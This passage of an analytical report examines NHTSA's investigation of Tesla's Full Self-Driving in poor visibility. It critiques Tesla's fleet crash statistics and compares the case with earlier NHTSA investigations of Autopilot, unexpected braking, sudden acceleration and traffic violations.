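| Road and weather conditions | 4 | FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions"; it "can operate in all conditions" |
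| How much attention the driver must pay | 4 | Musk's answer, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", to a user asking about texting; a video of a driver making espresso |
| How autonomous the car is | 4 | "effectively point-to-point autonomous transport in your own car" |
| Safety and unexpected situations | 3 | FSD can "adapt to unexpected scenarios in real-time" |

For each statement, NHTSA asked whether it matched what Tesla designed FSD to do, whether it matched what FSD had done in tests or on the road, and whether Tesla had corrected it or planned to. A Tesla probably has driven through a whiteout, and Tesla made the claim in reply to a video that appeared to show FSD doing something similar. But the claim could still mislead, because one successful drive does not show how often the system would fail in such weather or that a driver could relax.

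NHTSA also noted that the driver was recording the road with a camera or phone inside the cabin. If he was holding it while supervising FSD in poor visibility, he may have been slower to take over. In the meta-analysis, holding a device delayed takeovers by more than a second on average.

The statements probably did not influence most of the drivers in the nine crashes. The four posts about conditions date from June 2025 to March 2026, according to the timestamps encoded in their X identification numbers. The Rimrock crash happened long before the first post, and Tesla had probably already reported most of the others by then. The posts are more relevant to what drivers believe now, and to whether Tesla should expect people to use FSD in fog without much care. Tesla published the last post, which said that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", eleven days after NHTSA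 upgraded the investigation.

By contrast, Tesla's manual warns about fog and direct sun and calls visibility "critical" for FSD to operate. Tesla also tells drivers that "it is your responsibility" to learn the situations in which FSD may not work as expected. The company's website says that FSD "Drives for You", but a footnote says that active supervision is required.

Tesla can fairly argue that anyone who reads these warnings knows FSD may fail in fog, and that drivers can see fog for themselves. That argument is strong against a driver who continues at 65 miles an hour in thick fog while looking at a phone. It is weaker for glare, because the driver may have a clear view and no way of knowing that the cameras don't have one. It also depends on people remembering a page of the manual better than a post by the company's chief executive, and no survey discussed here tested whether they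 do.

Tesla may have better evidence than any outside researcher. NHTSA asked the company to assess how well customers' expectations match FSD's abilities in reduced visibility, and to provide its data on how quickly drivers react when they have to intervene. It also asked how Tesla chose its study participants, since employees who know the software well may respond faster than ordinary customers. Tesla could use cabin camera footage and alert logs to measure the time from an "FSD Degraded" message to the driver's first glance, and then to braking, on real roads and after hours of uneventful driving.

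## What fleet crash statistics can and cannot show

Tesla uses data from its customers' cars to calculate how often they crash with FSD engaged, and presents the results as proof that the system makes driving safer. These rates combine every kind of road and weather, but NHTSA's allegation concerns the small share of driving in which glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras.

### Tesla's published figures

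In November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than with human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026), from Motorhead, a newsletter critical of the company. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) gave more detailed US figures in July. Cars using FSD had one major collision per 5.5 million miles, while Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one per 2.2 million. For minor collisions, the rates were one per 1.6 million miles with FSD and one per 717,000 miles with manual driving.

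By that comparison, FSD is 2.5 times as safe as manual driving. The ninefold claim instead compares FSD with the average US driver. Earlier in 2026, Tesla's safety page listed one major collision per 660,000 miles for that driver and one per 5.3 million for FSD, according to Electrek. The FSD figure came from 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, as reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

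Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt pretensioner, deploys. It counts a collision as minor if no such restraint deploys but the car's speed changes by at least 8 kilometres an hour within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it.

### The choice of comparison

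On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA asking it to examine Tesla's safety claims (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They called Tesla's statistics misleading, drawing on a Reuters investigation from May. Tesla's finance chief had reportedly described a car using FSD as "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk had used a chart to claim 85 percent fewer crashes.

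One of the senators' objections is that the US average includes milder crashes than the FSD figure. Tesla estimates that average by dividing the miles that all vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car can need a tow even if no airbag deployed. The senators wrote that Tesla could have used a separate federal category for airbag deployments.

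Tesla says the data on towed vehicles are the closest match to its own definition. It rejected one federal database because about 72 percent of the crashes in it caused only property damage, and another because it covers only fatal crashes. This explains why Tesla chose the tow data, but not why it didn't restrict the comparison to crashes with airbag deployments. Some press accounts overstate the mismatch. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* describes the human figure as including minor fender benders, few of which would require a tow.

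Unreported crashes also bias the comparison against Tesla, because they make the average driver look safer. NHTSA estimates that drivers do not report 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. People probably do report most crashes that require a tow, though.

The age of the cars matters too. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, and vehicles that old often lack automatic braking. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of Tesla's November 2025 report, Philip Koopman argued that almost any new car would look safe compared with the average vehicle. Tesla accepts that its US average has limits and calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas the most direct one. Koopman also preferred that comparison, and calculated that it reduced FSD's highway advantage to 1.8 times.

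Even among Teslas, drivers use FSD on different roads. Tesla has published major collisions by road type for North America from January to October 2025, counting only FSD on cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer:

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Manual collisions per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% |
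| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% |
| Local | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% |

The overall reduction of 61 percent is larger than the reduction on three of the four road types, because a larger share of FSD miles than of manual miles is on highways, where crashes are rarer. At the manual crash rate for each road type, Teslas would have had about 752 major collisions over the miles driven with FSD, compared with the 382 they had. Adjusting for road type therefore lowers the reduction from 61 percent to 49 percent.

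The manual group also appears to include cars with older hardware, and people who pay for FSD may drive differently from those who don't. Koopman pointed to reports that FSD turns off in sun glare, leaving the human to drive in difficult conditions. Any crash there is likely to count as manual driving, while the miles counted for FSD are easier. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet comparisons do not control for weather, lighting or traffic, and do not prove that FSD caused the difference.

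Koopman concluded that Tesla's November 2025 report revealed nothing useful about how safe FSD is in practice. The breakdown by road type is better evidence than he had, and a difference of 370 collisions is far too large to be due to chance. But FSD is used on easier miles and in newer cars, which could explain part of the difference, and nobody outside Tesla can calculate how much.

Tesla's European figures are also weak because they are based on few crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reported 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres with FSD, a rate 4.1 times lower than for manually driven Teslas. Adjusting for the share of highway driving reduces that to about 3.4 times. Because chance has a large effect on such a small count, the true figure could be anywhere between about 2 and 6.

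### Crashes after the driver takes over

Under its five-second rule, Tesla counts a crash as manual driving if FSD disengaged more than five seconds before impact. Suppose FSD disengages in a dust cloud and the driver, who cannot see the road either, hits a stopped lorry seven seconds later. Tesla would count this as a manual driving crash, even though FSD had driven the car into the dust.

Koopman and the senators both object to Tesla's five-second window, noting that NHTSA's Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. Tesla says five seconds allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. Average takeover times in experiments are well below that, but some conflicts in Wang and Zhou's recordings lasted more than five seconds after the system disengaged.

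A 30-second window, by contrast, will include some crashes that have nothing to do with FSD, because a car going 65 miles an hour travels about 870 metres in that time. NHTSA used 15 seconds in its July letter on the visibility case. Tesla could show how much the choice matters by publishing its rates with all three windows.

Tesla's data may also omit some of the worst crashes. The company's cars report collisions automatically, but a violent impact can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knew of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Such omissions make Teslas look safer compared with the US average, which comes from police reports. They affect the comparison between FSD and manual driving less, because cars in both groups can lose their data, unless one group has more crashes violent enough to destroy the equipment.

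### How an overall rate can hide the defect

Even a perfectly fair overall rate could conceal a serious problem in poor visibility. If a share p of miles is in poor visibility, and the crash rate there is k times the rate r elsewhere, the overall rate R is

R = r × [1 + p(k − 1)]

If 1 percent of FSD miles are driven in poor visibility, and the crash rate there is ten times the rate in good visibility, the overall crash rate is only 9 percent higher than the good-visibility rate. If drivers usually turn FSD off in fog, so that only 0.2 percent of its miles are in poor visibility, the increase is less than 2 percent.

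If the first example held for Tesla's 2025 data, about 35 of the 382 major collisions would have happened in poor visibility, roughly 32 more than if those miles had been as safe as the rest. A count of 382 can vary by about 38 in either direction by chance, so nobody could detect the extra crashes from the total.

FSD could be safer than manual driving overall but more dangerous in poor visibility. The table below keeps Tesla's overall crash rates for 2025, adjusted for road type. For illustration, it assumes that poor visibility makes FSD ten times as likely to crash and human drivers three times as likely.

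| | Good visibility | Poor visibility | All miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of miles | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| FSD, collisions per million miles | 0.18 | 1.83 | 0.20 |
| Manual, collisions per million miles | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.39 |

Here FSD halves the overall crash rate, but its rate in poor visibility is nearly 60 percent higher. Other multipliers could make FSD safer in both conditions without changing the last column. Tesla's overall advantage therefore does not rebut NHTSA's allegation. As Koopman noted, NHTSA can seek a recall over a specific malfunction even if a car's overall crash rate is acceptable.

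The collision rates also measure FSD and its driver together. Tesla attributes the low rates partly to driver supervision and monitoring, which can prevent a crash when FSD fails to detect a fog bank.

Tesla also reports 74 to 84 percent fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD than in manual driving. That suggests fewer close calls in clear weather, but it could be misleading in poor visibility, because a car that relies on cameras might record no activation when they fail to detect an obstacle.

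Tesla does have one set of results for fog, from structured tests in six European cities. According to Alvarez, FSD passed 98.6 percent of scenarios in fog and 98.3 percent in clear weather. The scenarios included traffic lights, roundabouts and crosswalks. The results are modest evidence that FSD can handle city driving in some fog, but the density of the fog is unknown. A car approaching a crosswalk at low speed also needs far less visibility than one approaching a stopped lorry on a highway, and the pass rate does not measure whether FSD warns its driver. The weather results are all below Tesla's stated overall pass rate of 99 percent, so they must cover only some of the tests or use a different measure.

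### The data that would settle the question

In July, NHTSA requested crash records and monthly mileage by driving mode. These would give ODI a list of crashes in reduced visibility and the total distance driven, but not the distance driven in reduced visibility.

Without knowing what share of FSD's miles were driven in reduced visibility, an estimate of its crash rate in those conditions could be off by a factor of several. Suppose FSD had 40 crashes in reduced visibility and drove 2 billion miles in all conditions. The reduced-visibility rate would be 2 crashes per million miles if 1 percent of the miles were in such conditions, but 10 per million if the share were 0.2 percent.

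Tesla could estimate the missing distance from weather records, hand-labelled video and the sun's position, without relying on the detection software that is in question. It would need the same estimate for manual driving, since human drivers also crash more in bad visibility.

In the illustrative table, 19 million FSD miles in poor visibility produce about 35 major collisions, compared with 22 at the manual rate. A difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 50 comparisons, so a year of data could reveal a problem of that size. Detecting a smaller difference would take more miles. A high crash rate would not show whether the warnings had failed, so ODI also needs to know how often and how early FSD alerted the driver in those conditions.

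### What companies must report to NHTSA

The public has one other national source on these crashes, the reports that companies file under the Standing General Order. The order applies to manufacturers and operators of vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. When NHTSA issued it in 2021, companies had to report the most serious crashes within a day of learning about them. Since an amendment took effect in June 2025, they have had five days, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed a tow.

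The 2025 change complicates comparisons over time. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. That was a record, even though the order now covers fewer kinds of crash. However, more people are using the systems, and the reports do not include mileage. Tesla files about 85 percent of the industry's Level 2 reports, but Lambert accepts that this may be because its customers drive the most miles with driver assistance.

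Using the same reports, Motorhead calculated that Tesla crashes with airbag deployments rose from about 350 in January to September 2025 to 950 in the same months of 2026. These counts combine FSD with Autopilot and have no matching mileage, so they cannot support the claim in the newsletter's title that FSD has become less safe than humans.

Motorhead also noted that the share of FSD miles off the highway had risen from 36 to 42 percent in Tesla's reports since November 2025. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7 percent. The overall rate can therefore rise without any change in the software, and it can also stay nearly the same when the system fails in fog.

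In a May 2026 notice submitting the reporting programme to the White House budget office for review, NHTSA described the order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects. The senators wrote that NHTSA does not treat the order as a way to compare companies' safety. They want the agency to require mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions as well. If operating conditions included visibility, these reports would supply the breakdown missing from the current data. The senators also want reports of dangerous incidents without a crash, such as the near misses with children that former Tesla data labellers described to Reuters.

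The senators also asked why NHTSA lets Tesla redact so much of its crash reports. NHTSA's chief counsel can review confidentiality claims, so the senators inferred that the agency could reject Tesla's claims but has chosen not to.

### Late and missing reports

In March 2026, ODI mentioned limits in Tesla's data and labelling. These limits could keep a crash in poor visibility from being identified, either because Tesla has no record that FSD was in use or because it has the crash on file without a label for fog or glare.

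On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, into Tesla's late crash reports. An audit query checks whether a company is meeting its legal duties. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists more than 120 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the fault. NHTSA is also checking whether any reports are still outstanding and whether those Tesla filed are complete.

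The list includes report 7181, one of the four reports the visibility case began with. If other visibility crashes were also reported late, ODI may have underestimated the problem when it opened the case. A fault that only delayed reports would matter less by now than one that lost them, but the audit has not yet established that no reports are missing.

A rough comparison of two crash counts for 2025 gives some reason to look for under-reporting. Motorhead's figures imply that Tesla reported about 350 crashes with airbag deployments under the order from January to September, with FSD or Autopilot in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Tesla's own total of 382 covers only FSD on newer cars, with a five-second window, from January to October. The first count should be well above the second because it includes Autopilot, older cars and a longer window, yet it is lower. Some of the discrepancy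 arises because Tesla's total covers an extra month, includes Canada, and counts crashes in which a pretensioner fired but no airbag deployed. The comparison does not prove under-reporting, but NHTSA could check for it by matching the individual crashes in the two counts.

### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

Journalists have recovered some of what Tesla redacts. Lambert searches the local press for fatal crashes that match the time, city and vehicle in a report. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two matches from October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each crash, a 2020 Model 3 had stopped in a live freeway lane with driver assistance engaged, other vehicles hit it, and its driver died. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) reported further matches.

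A match of this kind is good evidence that a report refers to a particular crash. It does not show why the crash happened, or whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot. The Florida and Arizona crashes both happened at night, so sun glare did not cause them. In each case, either the software or the driver may have stopped the car, and Tesla would have explained which in the redacted narrative.

If a driver overrides FSD by pressing the accelerator two seconds before impact, the crash falls within both Tesla's five-second window and NHTSA's 30-second one, even though the driver was controlling the speed. In July 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, confirmed that a driver had overridden FSD in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).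 NHTSA is also investigating that crash. According to Motorhead, Tesla also marked its system as "verified engaged" in five robotaxi crashes that happened while a remote human operator was driving.

Even if the driver overrode FSD before a crash, the software may still have been at fault. The driver may have swerved because FSD was heading for a stopped car and had given no warning.

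## How NHTSA's other investigations of Tesla have gone

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, began in 2021 and led to a recall of about two million vehicles in December 2023. Like the visibility case, it concerned partial automation and drivers who did not step in, and NHTSA had to separate the driver's share of the blame from the software's. Several other Tesla investigations ended without a recall, and one into traffic violations by cars using FSD is still open.

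### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot on 13 August 2021 after a series of crashes in which Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles at the scenes of earlier collisions, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). On 8 June 2022 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22002. Fortune (2022) reported that the case then covered 830,000 vehicles and that NHTSA had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, which had injured 15 people and killed one.

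The investigation then grew far beyond emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the memo that closed it, describes a review of 956 crashes. ODI set 489 of them aside, mostly because the data were too thin, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 into three types:

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
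| The car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver switched off the steering function, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |

The last type happened because Autopilot combines Autosteer and adaptive cruise control. A driver who nudged the wheel hard enough turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane.

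Crashes with FSD Beta had almost no effect on the result. ODI reviewed 75 of them, including one fatal crash, but the counts in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) add up only if all 75 were among the 489 crashes ODI set aside. The Autopilot findings are therefore evidence of how NHTSA handles such a case, but they provide little evidence of how well FSD drives.

The central finding concerned driver attention. ODI had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. That time was at least five seconds in 59 of them and less than two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents where ODI could trace what the driver did, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

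These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks, so ODI blamed the design as well as the drivers. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks with a system that would operate almost anywhere, which led to foreseeable misuse. ODI also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems ODI tested paused their lane-centring and resumed it afterwards. ODI thought Autopilot's response discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving.

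NHTSA cannot simply repeat this argument in the visibility case. In thick fog at highway speed, even an attentive driver may not see a stopped vehicle five seconds before impact. The argument applies better to glare, because the driver may see a hazard that the cameras cannot detect. But the logs would look much the same whether the driver saw the hazard and relied on FSD to brake or was not watching. Cabin camera footage could help ODI distinguish the two cases.

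The 145 crashes on slippery roads may be the more useful precedent. Tesla recommended against using Autopilot in those conditions, but ODI still treated the crashes as evidence of a mismatch between what the system allowed and how well it kept drivers engaged. That weakens any defence based on the warnings in the FSD manual.

### The recall and Tesla's disagreement

ODI began reviewing its concerns with Tesla at a meeting on 16 October 2023. On 12 December, Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 vehicles with Autopilot without NHTSA having to order it.

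Tesla disagreed in its defect notice with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring, Electrek (2024) reported, but it agreed to add warnings. NHTSA presented the same notice as consistent with its own analysis, since Tesla had written that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Both accounts can be accurate, because a manufacturer can accept a recall without accepting the regulator's explanation of the crashes. Tesla could do the same with FSD and never concede that the software fails in fog.

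The remedy consisted entirely of software changes, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out in five parts:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off Autosteer without realising | An optional setting under which steering by hand turns off the cruise control too, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
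| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shut-offs, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Alerts are small and far from the driver's line of sight | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

None of these changes improved Autopilot's ability to detect an obstacle, which fits Tesla's description of the defect as one concerning drivers. A similar remedy for FSD would not address the detection half of the alleged defect.

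Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 vehicles by the end of 2025, or 98.8 percent of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that need a workshop visit could match that rate. But it shows only that the update was installed, and NHTSA soon doubted whether the update worked.

### The query into whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the engineering analysis, ODI opened a recall query, RQ24009, to examine the remedy. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip and five involved an accidental shut-off of Autosteer.

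The 20 crashes after the recall do not show that the remedy failed. They occurred over four months or so, a rate of fewer than five a month, whereas ODI had counted 216 crashes of the same types in roughly the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. This comparison is rough and probably makes the remedy look more effective than it was, because not every car received the update at once and ODI described its count as preliminary. Neither figure can show whether the remedy worked without the miles driven before and after the update, which NHTSA requested from Tesla in May 2024.

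Another of the agency's reasons came from its test centre, which compared cars with and without the update while the camera was obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began. This suggests that the update did little when a car could not use its camera to monitor the driver, but it does not show how well the update worked when the car could. NHTSA also objected that the setting meant to prevent accidental shut-offs was not on by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and could turn it off again while driving.

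ODI's last concern was that Tesla had released two further updates outside the recall, one to reduce crashes caused by aquaplaning and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turning lanes. ODI said in NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) that it would consider why Tesla had not included them. Tesla's update to the visibility detection software, begun in June 2024, raises the same issue, since the company has improved a safety function without calling the old version defective.

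In the May 2024 letter, NHTSA asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for each such update and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. It asked Tesla nearly the same question about traffic violations in December 2025 and about visibility in July 2026. The question therefore seems routine, and including it in the visibility letter is weak evidence that ODI has decided to seek a recall.

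NHTSA is not publicly known to have closed the query. By early December 2026, it had been open for more than 31 months, compared with less than 23 for the engineering analysis it followed. The query excludes FSD, so ODI's conclusions will apply only to Autopilot.

### The FSD Beta recall of February 2023

Tesla had filed an earlier recall during the same engineering analysis. NHTSA received it on 15 February 2023, eight months after the upgrade. It covered cars with FSD Beta because the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, enter a junction with a stop sign without fully stopping, or proceed on a steady yellow light without due caution. It could also respond too little to changes in the speed limit. NHTSA lists this recall and the December 2023 recall on its page for the Autopilot investigation.

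The recall shows that Tesla may recall FSD before an investigation ends, and for how the software drives as well as how it monitors the driver. It also shows that a software recall doesn't guarantee that a problem won't return. In October 2025, NHTSA again had reports of cars using FSD going straight from turn-only lanes, which Tesla had recalled cars to correct. Tesla had changed the software many times by then, so the cause may have been different.

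### Unexpected braking

NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking followed a surge of complaints in late 2021. Owners of 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars reported that the car braked on a clear road while Autopilot, FSD or adaptive cruise control was on. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 695,000 vehicles in February 2022. It closed the evaluation without action by Tesla in *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), a memo dated 29 June 2026.

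ODI counted reports on 25,900 individual vehicles, nearly 4 percent of those under investigation, and found no crashes. The car typically slowed by 10 to 20 miles an hour over one to three seconds. Slowing by 10 miles an hour over three seconds is gentle braking, but slowing by 20 in one second is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. The cars stayed in their lanes, and ODI judged that the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

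The reports had also nearly stopped. Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, without a recall, and ODI recorded 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. ODI noted that complaints had tended to rise around publicity, including the opening of its own investigation, so some of the fall may reflect fading attention. Still, NHTSA closed the case. The visibility case could also close without a recall if Tesla shows that newer software warns drivers in time.

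ODI found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. If the move increased false braking, at least at first, the early camera-only software did not bring the benefit expected from Musk's argument about noisy radar. The timing does not prove that removing radar was the cause, because Tesla was also replacing much of the software that interpreted the sensor data.

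Unexpected braking is the opposite of the error in the visibility case. Drivers notice it immediately, which helps explain why it led to thousands of complaints while NHTSA's visibility file contains none from owners.

According to Dashboard Symbols, NHTSA closed another investigation, into the remote parking feature Smart Summon, in April 2026, after Tesla had sent owners six software updates for it, the last in November 2025. In both cases the agency said that closing an investigation does not mean it has concluded that there is no defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

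### Sudden acceleration

On 4 December 2026 NHTSA denied a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas built from 2013 to 2023. Anyone may petition the agency to investigate a defect, and this petitioner argued that an electronic fault could make the cars accelerate by themselves. When NHTSA took up the petition in June 2023, its *Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023) described the claim as a theory and estimated that 1.8 million vehicles were involved.

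NHTSA found "no basis to correlate the petitioner's hypothesis with reports of sudden unintended acceleration", as quoted in Lee-Jones's *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (2026). The agency considered the likely cause to be driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) gave the same explanation. The number of incidents NHTSA examined is uncertain, but 凤凰网's *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026) put it at 23, all in cars being driven manually.

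The petitioner had asked NHTSA to reopen a question it had settled in January 2021. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* responded to Brian Sparks's December 2019 request to recall Teslas for an unidentified defect. According to 凤凰网, the agency found that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in every incident for which it had usable data. In March 2026, NHTSA denied a separate petition from someone who argued that Tesla's controls make such mistakes more likely (NHTSA, 2026).

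The acceleration petitions are poor guides to the visibility case, because outsiders proposed the defect and NHTSA never found evidence for it. In the visibility case, ODI itself reviewed the crashes and described a software failure. But the petitions show that a car's records can clear the manufacturer. Similar records counted against Tesla in the Autopilot investigation, because they showed hazards in plain view and drivers who reacted late. In the visibility case, records showing that drivers ignored early alerts would help Tesla a great deal.

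### FSD and traffic violations

NHTSA opened its other investigation of FSD, PE25012, on 7 October 2025, after reports that cars had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. The investigation covered an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents at that stage, including 14 crashes. Ten of the incidents injured a total of 23 people, and nobody died.

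In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with another vehicle. At least some of the cars had apparently stopped at the light first, which suggests that the software detected the signal or the junction and then made the wrong decision. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla later took action to address it there. Traffic violations are easier to prove, and to check after a fix, because investigators can return to a junction repeatedly but can't recreate the dust cloud or the exact angle of the sun in which an FSD car crashed.

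By 3 December 2025 NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports under the Standing General Order and four media reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The total of 80 was 38 percent higher than in October. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) gives the increase as 60 percent, which is a miscalculation. Complaints made up 18 of the 22 new entries, so publicity may explain part of the increase.

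Both FSD cases depend on whether the driver had a fair chance to intervene. In the traffic case, ODI is examining whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres prevent effective supervision, and it asked Tesla to judge for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. ODI reasoned similarly about Autopilot when it measured how long hazards had been visible. If ODI decides that drivers cannot reasonably intervene in time when a car pulls away from a red light without warning, the same reasoning would apply to a car that drives into glare without warning.

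Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but NHTSA extended the deadline at least three times:

| Tesla's request | Main material affected | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Several answers, including the list of incidents | 23 February |
| 19 February | Video and vehicle data for each incident | 9 March |
| 19 March | Timelines and assessments of the crashes | 17 April |

In January, Tesla said it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day. At that pace the review would take about 28 working days, roughly the length of the first extension, so the extension was reasonable on Tesla's figures. Tesla also cited the holidays and overlapping requests in other investigations, including the audit of its late crash reports (NHTSA, 2026). But Electrek questioned why a company with so much driving data needed months to retrieve files on known incidents.

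NHTSA's last recorded extension covered some of the most important evidence, the second-by-second account of each crash. Whether Tesla met the April deadline is not public. In September 2026 the case was still a preliminary evaluation with about 80 incidents and no recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), and no later change is known. By early December the case had been open for 14 months, six months beyond NHTSA's target. Tesla may also receive further extensions in the visibility case, beyond the six weeks it already has.

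### How much the earlier cases can predict

The table compares the cases, with durations to early December 2026 for those still open:

| Case | Incidents | Known harm | Alleged fault | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 467 relevant crashes | 14 deaths, 54 injuries | Weak checks on driver attention | 28 months to recall | Software recall |
| FSD Beta, 2023 | No count in the recall summary | None in the recall summary | Unsafe driving at junctions | Filed 8 months into the Autopilot engineering analysis | Software recall |
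| Unexpected braking | Reports on 25,900 vehicles | None | Braking on a clear road | 52 months | Closed |
| Sudden acceleration, 2023 petition | 23, by one press count | No reliable public total | Electronics fault | 41 months | Petition denied |
| Traffic violations | About 80 reports | 23 injuries in the first 58 incidents | Running red lights, wrong-way driving | 14 months so far | Open |
| Poor visibility | 9 crashes | 1 death, 1 injury | Failure to detect and warn | 26 months so far | Open |

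A large number of reports is not enough for a recall. NHTSA closed the braking case with 25,900 affected vehicles but upgraded the visibility case with nine crashes. Severity and whether the driver could easily correct the fault explain these decisions better than the number of reports does.

The visibility case is much smaller than the Autopilot case. ODI found one relevant Autopilot crash for about every 4,300 vehicles, compared with one visibility crash for every 356,000. Some of that gap exists because the visibility investigation covers a narrower subject. ODI also said that in the Autopilot case it had considered how each crash unfolded and had not relied on a simple comparison of crash rates between manufacturers. But with 467 Autopilot crashes, ODI could show a pattern even if it had misjudged dozens of them, while the visibility case has only nine, so two or three doubtful ones would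 matter.

The number of crashes in the visibility case could still grow. In the Autopilot case, the count rose from 16 published crashes into emergency vehicles and similar trucks to 467 crashes of several kinds, largely because ODI widened its review. ODI has begun a similar search in the visibility case by asking Tesla for every crash in reduced visibility that damaged property.

Tesla recalled Autopilot 18 months after NHTSA upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis, which was still open at the time. The same interval would put a visibility recall in September 2027, when NHTSA aims to finish the visibility analysis. One case is a weak basis for predicting a date, and the preliminary stage of the visibility investigation took 17 months, compared with 10 for Autopilot.

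This record is an even weaker basis for estimating the probability of a recall. Among these cases, only the Autopilot investigation has completed an engineering analysis, and it led to a recall. One recall out of one gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 to 100 percent, which rules out very little. Adding the braking, parking and acceleration cases would enlarge the sample, but none of them reached that stage, and NHTSA upgrades the cases it considers more serious.

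NHTSA may also have become more lenient. All the Tesla cases covered here that it closed in 2026 ended without a recall, while both recalls date from 2023. But the difference could also be because the braking and parking cases involved little harm and NHTSA found no evidence for the electronics theory. NHTSA upgraded the visibility case in March 2026, which suggests that leniency is not the whole explanation.

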